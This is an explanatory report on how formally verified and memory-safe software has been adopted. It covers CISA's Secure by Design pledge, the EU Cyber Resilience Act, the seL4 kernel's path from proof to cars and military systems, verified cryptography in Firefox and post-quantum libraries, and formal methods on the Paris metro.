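The closest thing to a public record of memory safety roadmaps is CISA's Secure by Design pledge, which 68 companies signed at its launch in May 2024. Hundreds have now signed, according to *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026), but a company can sign without publishing a roadmap. The most relevant of the pledge's seven goals is to reduce whole classes of vulnerability, and a company can work toward it by preventing SQL injection without fixing its memory faults. The pledge also focuses on business software and cloud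 services and excludes physical products, so its list of signers is little help in assessing controllers.

Some signers, including Cloudflare, Fortinet and BeyondTrust, appear to have mentioned memory safety roadmaps in their progress reports by May 2026. These mentions may fall well short of the six elements. The largest software companies have made very different promises. Google's published strategy for Android resembles what the agencies recommended, but sets no date for removing the last of the old C and C++ code. In December 2025, the Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt announced the far more ambitious goal of eliminating every line of C and C++ from the company by 2030. Hunt soon explained that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI, so customers could not have relied on the goal as a product roadmap.

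Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led CISA's Secure by Design campaign, left the agency in the spring of 2025, more than half a year before the deadline. DiMolfetta reported in November 2026 that they had started their own organization for software safety. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) describes the agency as "still recovering from major workforce cuts" when it published a four-year strategy in October 2026. After these losses, CISA would have found it hard to press hundreds of manufacturers for documents they were not required to write.

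Without a count, nobody can say whether the deadline succeeded. It fell a little over three years after the NSA's first guidance, and the agencies wanted only plans by then. A roadmap comes before the production stage, so a manufacturer that met the deadline still had all three stages of the lag ahead of it.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is legally binding, unlike the US guidance. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, including industrial controllers. It excludes some products that have their own safety laws, such as cars, medical devices and certified aircraft equipment.

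The EU's Cyber Resilience Act entered into force on December 10, 2024, but its reporting duties begin on September 11, 2026. From then, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The main requirements for design and maintenance apply from December 11, 2027.

A manufacturer that breaks the essential requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €50 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw or recall a product.

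The Act does not require memory safety, a memory-safe language or a memory safety roadmap. Manufacturers must assess the risks and design each product to an appropriate level of security. They may not sell it with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they must limit the ways an attacker can reach it and reduce the damage from a successful attack. A company can meet these requirements with carefully tested C if its safeguards match the risks, while Rust firmware with a publicly known factory password would probably fail.

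Even so, the law gives manufacturers a financial reason to reduce memory faults. They must handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally free, throughout a support period of at least five years, unless the product is expected to be used for less time. Every memory fault found in that period therefore costs the manufacturer money, and a badly handled one could bring a fine. *Use-After-Free Landscape*, a set of technical notes on memory faults, calls this "implicit pressure toward memory-safe languages." It is too early to measure any such pressure, because the main duties have not yet begun. Some vendors may find it cheaper to improve their testing, or to use AI to find and fix faults in their existing C.

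This design partly avoids the objection about favoring firms that have already migrated, since a company can choose the cheapest way to secure its product. But buyers still won't know whether a compliant controller is memory-safe, only that its maker has accepted legal responsibility for its security, which is a stronger assurance than a voluntary roadmap.

The Act will also take a long time to change the equipment in use. It applies to each unit sold, so a controller designed in 2020 has to comply if its maker is still selling it in 2028. But a unit that reached the market before December 11, 2027 is exempt from the design rules unless someone substantially modifies it later, although its maker still has to report attacks on it. Identical spare parts are also exempt. If a circuit board fails in 2035 in a controller bought in 2026, the plant could lawfully replace it with an exact copy that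 runs the same C firmware.

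## The seL4 operating-system kernel, from proof in 2009 to cars in 2024

Neither the US roadmaps nor the EU law calls for a formal proof from manufacturers, although the operating-system kernel seL4 has had one since July 2009. Its developers worked at NICTA, a public research organization in Australia. In September 2024, 15 years after the proof, the Chinese carmaker NIO began mass-producing a car that runs seL4. Most of what outsiders know about those years comes from the developers, especially Gernot Heiser of UNSW Sydney, who leads the research group behind seL4 and has been fairly open about its failures.

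### What the kernel does and what the proofs cover

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. In Linux it includes device drivers, file systems and network code, so an overflow in a network driver can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A microkernel keeps only the few functions that need full control, such as dividing up memory and passing messages. Everything else runs as ordinary programs that can't access one another's memory. On a pump controller built this way, an attacker who exploited the same overflow would control only the network driver. They could cut the controller off from the network but couldn't overwrite the program that runs the pump.

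This works only if the microkernel has no exploitable faults of its own. Heiser's article *seL4* (2026) notes that the commercial microkernel systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx have all had critical vulnerabilities. But a microkernel is small enough to prove correct, unlike Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code.

The 2009 proof shows that the C code does only what the specification allows, a property called functional correctness. The researchers wrote a specification of every kernel operation and a more detailed version that a computer could run. They proved that each step of the C code matches a step of the detailed version, and that each of those matches a step of the specification. Most of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every operation. For example, a reference to a program's thread record must always point to memory that contains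 such a record. The proof implies that no request, however malicious, can make the kernel overflow a buffer, crash or loop forever.

Since a specification can itself be flawed, the team went on to prove that seL4 can enforce three security properties. Integrity means a program can't change data without permission, and confidentiality means it can't obtain data without permission. Availability means other programs can't stop it from getting the resources it is entitled to. seL4 can guarantee this partly because, unusually, it has no memory pool of its own. A program that needs the kernel to create something must supply some of its own memory, so a faulty program can run out of memory but can't use up another program's.

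By 2013 the researchers also had a tool that proves that the compiled binary behaves as the C proofs assume. Each time the kernel is compiled with GCC, an ordinary compiler, the tool checks the output, so users don't have to trust GCC. CompCert's developers instead proved the compiler itself correct.

### Eleven, 20 or 25 person-years

Published figures for the effort behind the proof differ because they include different work. Proving seL4 itself took 11 person-years. The researchers spent about nine more on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, which gives the 20 person-years mentioned earlier. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Heiser's group, Trustworthy Systems, puts the total at about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and coding. It estimates that doing everything again would take less than 10.

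The kernel had about 8,500 lines of C at the time, and the proof was 200,000 lines long, more than 20 for every line of code. The proof did not cover about 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel. The group found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through early testing and student projects that ran the kernel, and the other 144 during the proof.

*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of the proof at $350 a line, or about $3 million. *Proof Statistics* compares this kind of work with conventional certification at a high security level, which gives less assurance and, by an industry rule of thumb, costs $1,000 a line. The comparison is rough and comes from people with an interest in the result. But the cost of the proof can't explain why manufacturers were slow to use seL4, because public funders had already paid for it and the developers later gave the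 kernel away.

### A helicopter rebuilt piece by piece

Companies could hardly have used seL4 in the first five years after the proof. According to *10 Years seL4* (microkerneldude, 2019), a post on Heiser's blog, intellectual-property arrangements made it useless for anything except internal research and teaching. It became open source on July 29, 2014. For most manufacturers, the delay between seL4 becoming available and its use in NIO's car was therefore ten years rather than 15.

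The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had started earlier, with its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which tested from 2012 to 2017 whether formal methods could protect vehicles from attack. The largest aircraft in the program was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. One of its two computers flies the aircraft. The other, the mission computer, communicates with the ground and manages the camera. It originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux.

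DARPA hired professional attackers to test the helicopter before anyone changed it. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the attackers broke in within an hour through configuration and memory faults in components from outside suppliers. They could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers moved the mission computer to seL4 in four steps:

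1. They put the whole old system, including Linux, into a virtual machine running on seL4. This added no security but made the next step possible.
2. They split the system into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. One communicated with the ground station, and another used the camera for navigation.
3. They rewrote the critical parts as small programs that run directly on seL4. The ground link, the encryption and the mission manager moved to Ivory, a memory-safe language. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine.
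4. They analyzed what an attacker who controlled one part could do to the others.

Boeing's engineers did most of this work, with some help from the researchers. seL4 was running on the helicopter's hardware in March 2014, and the helicopter flew with it in July 2015, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

In February 2017 attackers targeted the helicopter in flight, with a safety pilot on board. They had all the source code, and the engineers had given them full control of the camera's virtual machine, from which they tried to change the helicopter's route. A second attack came from an infected USB device. The attackers compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the safe operation of the aircraft. A small quadcopter rebuilt with the same methods also withstood attacks that had given complete control of the original version.

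Cofer and colleagues report that the attackers found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. The tests excluded radio jamming, however, and anyone who stole an authorized operator's identity could still have commanded the helicopter. Its flight computer also kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof. The engineers accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

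This approach would suit old industrial equipment because a vendor wouldn't have to rewrite everything. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher, the founding manager of HACMS, writes that the program left code that wasn't critical to security in isolated "legacy" partitions. A maker of pump controllers could do the same with its old C code and rebuild only the part that handles network messages. The controller would need a processor with suitable memory-protection hardware, which the smallest controllers lack. The quadcopter's flight computer had so few resources that it ran eChronos, a much simpler verified system.

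### From CSIRO's exit to the ONVO L60

HACMS brought seL4 more research money but few customers outside defense. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had absorbed NICTA in 2015. In April 2020 the developers set up the seL4 Foundation, partly so that the kernel would no longer depend on a single organization. In May 2021 CSIRO announced that it was dropping the whole seL4 research group.

Heiser's January 2022 conference talk, *The seL4 Foundation*, calls this "a near-death experience for seL4." Staff and students had job offers within days, and Heiser thought the team would have broken up within weeks if UNSW had not offered to fund it until the end of the year. A manufacturer choosing a kernel for equipment with a 20-year life had reason to worry, because in 2021 a large share of the people who could maintain the proofs worked for one group with no secure funding.

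NIO began its seL4 project that same year with two or three people. *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (Qu, 2024) reports that the team grew to about 40 between 2022 and 2024 as it built SkyOS-M, an operating system on top of seL4. The engineers had to write their own services for memory, files, devices and networking, and found few developers who knew microkernels. Even if the team averaged only 20 people over those two years, it put in 40 person-years, twice the labor that went into the original proof and its tools. In this case the product stage probably needed more labor than the production stage.

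The first car with SkyOS-M was the ONVO L60. In 2024 NIO used seL4 only for body control, which typically includes functions such as door locks and lights, and still listed safety certification of the core services as future work. NIO's total from 2024 of more than 600,000 cars with SkyOS covers a family of operating systems, most of which don't use seL4. NIO has since put seL4 into updated versions of other models, according to Heiser's 2026 article.

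### Why few companies could use it

In the 2022 talk, Heiser blamed the slow uptake on a steep learning curve and on development that wasn't really open until the foundation existed. The 2026 article puts more weight on what the kernel leaves out. seL4 has no file system, network stack or device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes." Even two programs that only exchange a message need about 50 kernel objects, which a developer has to create and connect correctly.

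Few people know how to do this well. Most of the successful products came from companies that worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several UNSW graduates. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* reports that a number of companies that tried on their own apparently gave up after a few years. Heiser's 2024 lecture *seL4 in the Real World & seL4 Research at TS@UNSW* describes the result as "everyone builds their own" and, under the heading "Stop The Train Wrecks!", introduces the group's remedy.

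That remedy is LionsOS, an open-source operating system for embedded equipment. The designer of a device lists its programs and the channels between them before building the system, and a tool called Microkit sets up the kernel objects. Each module has one job. If several programs share a network connection, a single module decides which program's data goes first, and a designer who wants a different rule replaces only that module. Fixing the list of programs in advance suits a pump controller, whose tasks hardly change, but LionsOS isn't meant for phones or servers.

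The modules are much smaller than their Linux equivalents. A second-year student wrote a LionsOS driver for one common Ethernet controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. If nobody has written a new driver, LionsOS can run the Linux driver in its own virtual machine, though Heiser advises against this for safety-critical devices. Splitting a system into many modules used to make it slow because the processor has to keep switching between them. In the developers' measurements, however, LionsOS outperformed Linux on workloads that required a lot of switching.

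Companies can also buy Kry10 OS, a commercial system built on seL4, and Genode offers Sculpt OS for general-purpose computers. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that these systems had removed the usability barrier. He may be right, but there is still little evidence. LionsOS runs the seL4 Foundation's website, and at least one company is putting it into products. Heiser estimates that LionsOS won't be fully verified until 2027, so a manufacturer that adopts it today gets mostly unproved services running on a proved kernel.

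### What remained unproved in 2026

The guarantee has always depended on how a device uses seL4. In *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, Lewis (2024) describes seL4 as the world's most highly assured kernel, with the footnote "only when running on a single core." Many current processors have several cores, and the ordinary multicore version of seL4 is hard to prove because it lets cores work on the same data at the same time to run faster. The current project avoids this problem by running a separate copy of the kernel on each core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the project's completion for the third quarter of 2028, 19 years after the first proof.

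Control over processor time took almost as long. A pump's control loop might need 20 milliseconds of computing in every 100, and a busy network driver must not be able to take them. In 2018, the developers introduced a version of seL4 that can limit how much processor time each program uses. Heiser, Klein and Andronick (2020), in *seL4 in Australia*, expected its proof in early 2020. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the proofs, announced the proof of functional correctness in June 2026, and only for RISC-V processors. The proof for the far more common 64-bit Arm processors is still to come. The original seL4, without these time limits, got its confidentiality proof on 64-bit Arm in August 2026.

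Some proved features were also hard to use. To get the confidentiality guarantee, developers had to give each group of programs a fixed share of processor time for the whole life of the system. Proofcraft removed this restriction in 2026, so a device can now use one schedule while it starts up and another in normal operation.

Other gaps in the proofs have existed from the beginning. *The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022) listed the boot code as unverified, and in March 2026 the proofs still assumed that this code and a small amount of assembly code were correct. The proofs also don't rule out timing leaks, in which one program learns a secret from how long another takes. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the developers devoted version 17.0.0, released in 2026, mainly to fixing problems in unverified configurations and auditing code outside the proofs.

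Even a complete kernel proof wouldn't show that a whole device is safe. Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta argued in a keynote at the seL4 Summit (2026) that a system can still be unpredictable when every component behaves exactly as proved.

### Unseen users and civilian infrastructure

The public record probably understates how widely companies use seL4, since nobody has to report using open-source software. Heiser wrote in 2019 that the developers knew of only a fraction of the projects and sometimes discovered one by accident. During the crisis of 2021, companies the developers had never heard of, which were already building seL4 into products, joined the foundation to sustain the kernel. The foundation's membership revenue rose tenfold in about two months.

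Militaries do use seL4. UNSW's *Trustworthy systems* reports that several defense forces use AltaCrypt, a secure communication device from the Australian company Penten, and Heiser's 2026 article mentions national security systems without naming them. Militaries had research programs to pay for the engineering and strong reasons to want isolation, so it makes sense that they adopted seL4 first. However, their use of it does not protect civilian infrastructure such as water plants.

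Even counting the hidden commercial users, seL4 is unlikely to be widely deployed. The tenfold rise in revenue started from about half a dozen members, and a company building a kernel into a product may be years from selling it. In 2025, four years after those companies came forward, *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* still described seL4 as "not widely deployed." The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which pays for some of the proofs and might be expected to know of confidential uses, said in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 20th Anniversary* (2024) that it would love to see seL4 become "more mainstream."

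A kernel can reach many devices without their owners noticing, because the chip or phone maker chooses it. Older, unverified relatives of seL4 run on billions of Qualcomm modem chips and in the security processor of Apple's iOS devices. Heiser knew about these deployments, however, and would probably have heard of any similar use of seL4.

The evidence for use in infrastructure is weaker still. In 2020 Heiser, Klein and Andronick wrote that medical devices and industrial control systems using seL4 were under development. Heiser's 2026 article, which sets out to show that seL4 is ready for use, names two civilian deployments in finished products: NIO's cars and SureVoice, MEP's system for communication between aircraft and the ground. SureVoice is the closer of the two to critical infrastructure. The article mentions no power station, water plant or hospital, although Heiser had every reason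 to include one if he was free to name it.

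## Verified cryptography in browsers and the verified TLS library few adopted

seL4 took ten years to get from its open-source release to a mass-produced car. A piece of verified cryptography got from its first publication into Firefox in eight months. It came from Project Everest, which Microsoft Research started in 2016 with the French research institute Inria and Carnegie Mellon University. The project also worked on miTLS, an implementation of TLS with proofs. TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. Few products ever used miTLS. The two efforts shared many developers, a programming language and a set of proof tools, so comparing them says more about the causes of fast uptake than comparing either with seL4.

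### From publication to product

HACL* is Everest's library of cryptographic routines. *Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F\** (2017) described an early version in March. On September 13, Mozilla (2017) announced that the test version of Firefox contained HACL*'s code for Curve25519, a method that two computers use to agree on a secret key. Ordinary users got it with Firefox 57 in November. According to Mozilla's later list of releases, Firefox 60 added two more routines, ChaCha20 and Poly1305, which encrypt and authenticate data.

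The Everest researchers later combined HACL* with verified assembly code in a larger library, EverCrypt. Fiat-Crypto, a separate project at MIT, generates C code for the arithmetic behind methods like Curve25519. *The Last Mile* (2019) reports that Chrome and Android were using Fiat-Crypto's code by April 2019, a month before the Fiat-Crypto developers presented their main paper.

| Verified code | Published | Early product | Lag |
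|---|---|---|---|
| HACL*, Curve25519 | March 2017 | Firefox 57, November 2017 | 8 months |
| HACL*, ChaCha20 and Poly1305 | March 2017 | Firefox 60, May 2018 | 14 months |
| Fiat-Crypto | May 2019 | Chrome and Android, by April 2019 | None |
| EverCrypt, Curve25519 | 2019 | Linux kernel, 2020 | About 1 year |
| HACL*, SHA-2 hash functions | 2017 | Python 3.12, October 2023 | About 6 years |

These lags exclude the research that came before publication. HACL* is written in F*, a language that dates from 2011, more than six years before Firefox used HACL*. Even that lag is much shorter than Redwine and Riddle's 15 to 20 years.

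Python took the longest to adopt verified cryptography, and did so only after October 2022, when a researcher disclosed a buffer overflow in the SHA-3 code it had copied from the algorithm's designers. Python's developers then replaced their built-in hash functions with those from HACL*, as the retrospective *Project Everest* (Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Most copies of Python still get the common hash functions from OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS and cryptography library, and keep the verified ones as a fallback. Counting the products that include verified code can therefore overstate how much it is used.

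Browsers update themselves, so most Firefox users probably had the new code within weeks. Mbed TLS, the encryption library for small devices, also contains verified code from Everest, but a manufacturer has to enable it, and the new firmware then spreads as slowly as any other firmware update.

### What the proofs cover

Curve25519 needs arithmetic on numbers of up to 255 bits, but an ordinary processor handles 64 bits at a time. Programmers therefore split each number into pieces and carry from one piece to the next, as people do with decimal digits on paper. If the code misses a carry, the answer is wrong. If this happened for only one input in 2^64, a tester trying a million random inputs a second would need almost 600,000 years, on average, to find the error. An attacker might be able to work out such an input directly. A proof that the arithmetic is correct covers every input. The slides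 *HACL\* in Mozilla Firefox* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2018) list arithmetic errors in OpenSSL and in two small libraries by expert cryptographers.

HACL*'s proofs also cover memory safety and timing. Suppose a program checks a 16-byte authentication code one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker who can precisely measure the delay learns how many bytes were right, and can find the whole code in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts instead of up to 2^128. To prevent such leaks, HACL* gives secret numbers their own type. The F* checker rejects any program that divides a secret number, uses it to look up a table entry or uses it to choose between two branches, since the time these operations take can depend on the secret. This protection applies to the source code, and a C compiler may still introduce branches that the source code avoided.

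Cryptography suits this kind of proof because each routine is small and has an exact mathematical definition in a public standard. These definitions rarely change, so a finished proof stays useful for years. Nobody could define the correct behavior of a whole browser so exactly. Ahman and colleagues put the ratio of proof to code in projects like HACL* at about two to one, compared with more than 20 to one for seL4. The gap also reflects better automation and the ability of HACL*'s developers to prove one general routine and generate several C versions from it.

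### How the routines got into Firefox

Firefox's cryptography library, NSS, was full of legacy code. According to Beurdouche and colleagues, its developers considered redesigning the library completely or hiring more people, then decided to improve it step by step with formal verification. Curve25519 was a convenient place to start. It takes a secret key and the other side's public value and returns a shared secret, so Mozilla could replace its code without changing anything around it.

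HACL*'s developers made this kind of drop-in replacement easy by letting a project copy a handful of files for the one algorithm it wanted instead of depending on the entire library. The new code was also faster. In Mozilla's measurements on 64-bit machines, it performed Curve25519's central calculation 19,500 times per second, up from 15,100. This mattered because Mozilla would not generally accept slower code, even if it was verified.

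The main objections were about style. The Everest researchers wrote and proved their routines in F* and then used a compiler, KaRaMeL, to turn them into C. They knew the C had to be readable, but hadn't expected Mozilla's engineers to inspect the generated code as closely as a colleague's work. The following invented example is typical of what the reviewers disliked:

```c
uint64_t uu__104 = a << 3;
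uint64_t uu__105 = uu__104 + b;
return uu__105;
```

They wanted this instead:

```c
return (a << 3) + b;
```

Both versions do the same thing, but a reviewer has to keep track of two meaningless names in the first one, and a real routine could have dozens. The engineers also objected to unused function arguments, empty branches and code that could never run. They wanted more parentheses as well, because KaRaMeL had printed as few as C allows, and hardly anyone remembers that C reads `a << 3 + b` as a shift by `3 + b`.

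The researchers met these objections by changing KaRaMeL, the compiler that generates the C. If they had edited the C by hand, the same problems would have returned in the next version, and each edit could have introduced an error that no proof covered. They also merged the output of many small F* modules into a few C files. Mozilla added the proof tools to its own automated checks.

Readable C also reassured customers that they could maintain the code themselves if the researchers disappeared, a risk that seL4 users faced in 2021. The proof no longer applies once an engineer edits the C by hand, but the product still works.

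Personal contact also helped, as members of the project interned at Mozilla and met other maintainers at workshops. They adapted the code to each customer, and for Python they had to revise their proofs to allow for the computer running out of memory. No outside customer asked for EverCrypt's automatic selection of the fastest routine for each processor, one of its more ambitious features, because most already had their own way of choosing. By 2026, NSS had taken about 17 algorithms from HACL*.

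### Why miTLS didn't replace OpenSSL

Verified cryptographic routines leave most of a TLS library unproved. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 let anyone read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, because OpenSSL used the length that the sender had put in a message without checking it. The mistake was in the code that handles TLS messages, so a verified TLS library could have prevented it, but a perfect Curve25519 routine would not have.

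Microsoft and Inria began miTLS around 2010. Its developers wrote the original version in F#, a high-level language, as a reference for studying the protocol, not as a product. Everest set out to rewrite it in F*, generate C code from the rewrite and prove the whole implementation secure, including its support for TLS 1.3, the new version of the protocol.

The researchers wrote a complete implementation of TLS 1.3 that could communicate with other companies' software. They also verified the record layer, which encrypts the data once a connection exists. But they never finished the proof of the handshake, in which the two sides agree on a protocol version and secret keys. A handshake is much harder to verify than a cryptographic routine because an attacker can alter messages, replay old ones or try to force both sides to use a weaker version of TLS. The researchers had a detailed proof on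 paper, but the pandemic made collaboration harder and team members moved on before anyone connected it to the code.

Even with a finished proof, miTLS's interface would have been an obstacle to adoption. The TLS standard specifies which bytes two computers exchange, but not which functions a library offers to the programs that use it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that miTLS's functions are fundamentally different from OpenSSL's, so developers would have had to rewrite their applications to switch. They also couldn't adopt miTLS one file at a time, the way Mozilla had adopted HACL*.

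miTLS did get into one important product for a while. Around 2018 Microsoft began work on msquic, its implementation of QUIC, a newer internet protocol that relies on the TLS 1.3 handshake. Windows' own TLS library, Schannel, didn't support TLS 1.3 yet, so msquic used miTLS by default. Once Schannel caught up, it took over. Microsoft already maintained Schannel for the rest of Windows, and miTLS, with its unfinished handshake proof and an unverified memory allocator, had no complete guarantee to set against that.

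The work on miTLS still influenced TLS software that contains none of its code. While TLS 1.3 was in draft, the miTLS developers helped find and fix a weakness that let an attacker force a connection to use an older, more vulnerable version of TLS. Everyone who uses TLS 1.3 through OpenSSL benefits from that fix.

EverParse, another part of Everest, suggests that a drop-in replacement can succeed even without an existing mathematical specification. It generates verified C code that checks the format of incoming messages. Microsoft wanted it for Azure's network software, where the behavior of old code mostly defined the formats. Engineers had to reconstruct the rules for more than a hundred kinds of messages, and they compared the old and new versions extensively to avoid breaking anything. The product teams allowed a slowdown of at most 2%, and the new code stayed below that limit. Since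 2021 it has checked the outer headers of every message that enters or leaves that system. EverParse is probably a better model for an old pump controller than Curve25519 is, because few controllers come with an exact specification of what their firmware should accept.

### Post-quantum cryptography since 2024

A large quantum computer could break Curve25519, and attackers can record encrypted traffic now to read it later. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Vendors needed new code anyway, so they had less reason to prefer their existing code over a verified version.

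Cryspen, a company where some of Everest's researchers now work, had its version ready seven months before the final standard and announced it on January 16 in *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust* (Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada, 2024). The work also helped uncover a timing flaw in other implementations, which divided secret numbers in a way that could reveal a private key. Less than four weeks later, in *Intent to prototype*, Schanck (2024) told Firefox developers of plans to test the new method. OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, included Cryspen's code in a release in September 2024, eight months after the announcement. Cryspen (2025) still described moving from a verified implementation to large-scale deployment as "hard." To win over users, it promoted its code's speed, which was about twice that of Google's reference version on some processors.

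Large companies have since verified their own code. Amazon helped start mlkem-native, an open-source version of ML-KEM, in 2024. Amazon's *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* reports that it runs 1.5 to 2.78 times as fast as earlier implementations, and Kostic (2026) notes that many outside programs use it through rustls, a popular TLS library in Rust. The proofs guarantee more about the assembly code than about the C code. Amazon Web Services (2026) counts 36 proofs about ML-KEM's assembly code, which cover correctness, memory safety and timing. The 191 proofs about its C code cover memory safety and correct use of data types, and only some extend to full correctness. Apple has published proofs that its own ML-KEM and ML-DSA code follows the standards.

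Microsoft has changed its approach to the problem that Mozilla's reviewers raised. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) write that ten years after HACL*, engineers still distrust generated code and doubt that a product team could maintain it. They instead verified Rust code as Microsoft's programmers had written it, with AI agents writing many of the proofs. This code included the SHA-3 and ML-KEM routines already deployed in SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library of Windows, and they found minor flaws. When a vendor verifies code that it already ships, there is almost no product stage left. But unlike HACL*'s proofs, these don't cover timing.

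### Flaws in verified libraries

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that in nine years of use, HACL*'s developers twice found errors in the specifications they had proved the code against. More often, users found bugs in the about 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the 135,000 generated lines. For example, some of that C used the wrong byte order on processors the developers had not tested.

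The translation from F* to C can also go wrong. Ahman and colleagues list six bugs in KaRaMeL and its supporting code that neither the proofs nor the C compiler caught. In one, (255 + 1) / 2 came to 0 in the proved program because 8-bit numbers wrap around to zero after 255. The generated C calculated with wider integers, so the result was 128.

Cryspen's newer library, libcrux, has had more serious problems. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and four were in specifications and proofs. One of the nine, a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was a message counter that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which could let an attacker forge messages.

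One of the specification errors was a rounding mistake that is easy to check by hand. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 into d bits and later expands them. Under the standard, a compressed value x expands to 3329x / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, a program adds half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing and dropping the remainder. Cryspen's specification always added 1,664, which is correct only for compression. With d = 1, the value 1 should expand to (3329 + 1) / 2 = 1,665, but the specification gave 2,496.

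The Rust code that users ran was correct, but its specification was wrong. The proof checker should have caught the mismatch, but the build settings made it accept the relevant part without checking. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026; CE Labs is Cryspen) describes another case, in which a proof contained the false statement that a 12-bit number always fits into one bit. The checker skipped that proof by default because it was slow to check, yet the documentation listed the module as fully verified.

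Bhargavan had written on February 12, 2026, that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. This is defensible if "verified" means code with machine-checked proofs, but a user who relied on the documentation would have believed that more of the library met that standard. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, does cryptographic audits and was in an open dispute with Cryspen, so its tone calls for some caution, but the errors are in public code, where anyone can check them.

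In March, Symbolic Software's *CE Labs’ Approach to TLS* (2026) reported five more flaws in Cryspen's TLS software. One of the affected programs was Bertie, a Rust implementation of TLS 1.3 whose developers had combined several proof tools to complete what miTLS left unfinished. Bertie's proofs cover separate aspects of the program, and no single theorem yet covers the whole protocol's security.

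Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, but also found that the two organizations differed greatly in how they documented their proofs and whether they checked them automatically. A manufacturer that wants to use verified cryptography in a controller therefore has to find out which parts the proofs cover and whether a machine checked those proofs for the version it plans to ship.

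## Railways, aircraft, chips and cloud services, where formal methods took hold

Mozilla adopted verified cryptography by replacing one small routine at a time. Railways, aircraft makers, chipmakers and Amazon have used formal methods on much larger systems, in some cases for more than 25 years. The term "formal methods" is broader than "formal verification" and covers any mathematical analysis of a system, including checks on a design before anyone has written code for it.

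In all four industries, an organization that stood to lose heavily from a failure could also order the use of formal methods, although aircraft makers needed their regulators' consent.

| Industry | Early use | Who would pay for a failure | Who could order the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris metro | Driverless Line 14, 1998 | The operator, RATP, and its passengers | RATP, through its contracts |
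| Airliners | Airbus A380, 2002 | The manufacturer, airlines and passengers | The manufacturer, if the certification authorities agreed |
| Processors | Intel and AMD, after 1994 | The chipmaker, if customers insist on replacements | The chipmaker |
| Cloud services | Amazon, 2011 | Amazon and its customers | Amazon |

### Line 14 and the B method

RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, turned to formal methods because it had doubts about SACEM, an almost finished system that automatically keeps trains on the RER A suburban line from going too fast. Work on SACEM had begun in 1977. Engineers described its code, more than 60,000 lines, in a mathematical notation called Z. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that they found about 20 unsafe scenarios and corrected them before the system carried passengers in 1989.

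RATP wanted proof from the start for its first driverless line. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who had helped with the SACEM analysis, had since developed the B method, in which engineers begin with a short specification and add detail in steps. At each step, a tool lists the statements, called proof obligations, that the engineers have to prove to show that the new version still satisfies the previous one.

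In a simplified, invented example, the specification for a train might say that the point where it must stop, L, can't lie beyond the rear of the train ahead, r:

L ≤ r

The first step divides the track into sections and sets L to s, the start of the nearest occupied section ahead. The engineers must then prove that s ≤ r, which holds as long as the sensors report every section that contains part of a train. The next step uses a loop to search a list for that section, and the engineers must prove that the loop ends, stays within the list and picks the nearest occupied section. Once the description is detailed enough, another tool translates it into Ada.

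Matra Transport, now part of Siemens, used this method for all of Line 14's safety-critical software. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) puts the B description at over 115,000 lines, with 27,800 proof obligations. The tools proved more than 90% of these automatically. People had to help with 8.1%, or about 2,250, which took 7.1 person-months according to a 2014 mailing-list post, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*. That is about half an hour each. The total excludes the much larger job of writing the descriptions, so it isn't comparable with the 11 person-years for seL4. The post gives 86,000 lines for the resulting Ada code, while Bonvoisin gives 150,000, perhaps because they counted different parts.

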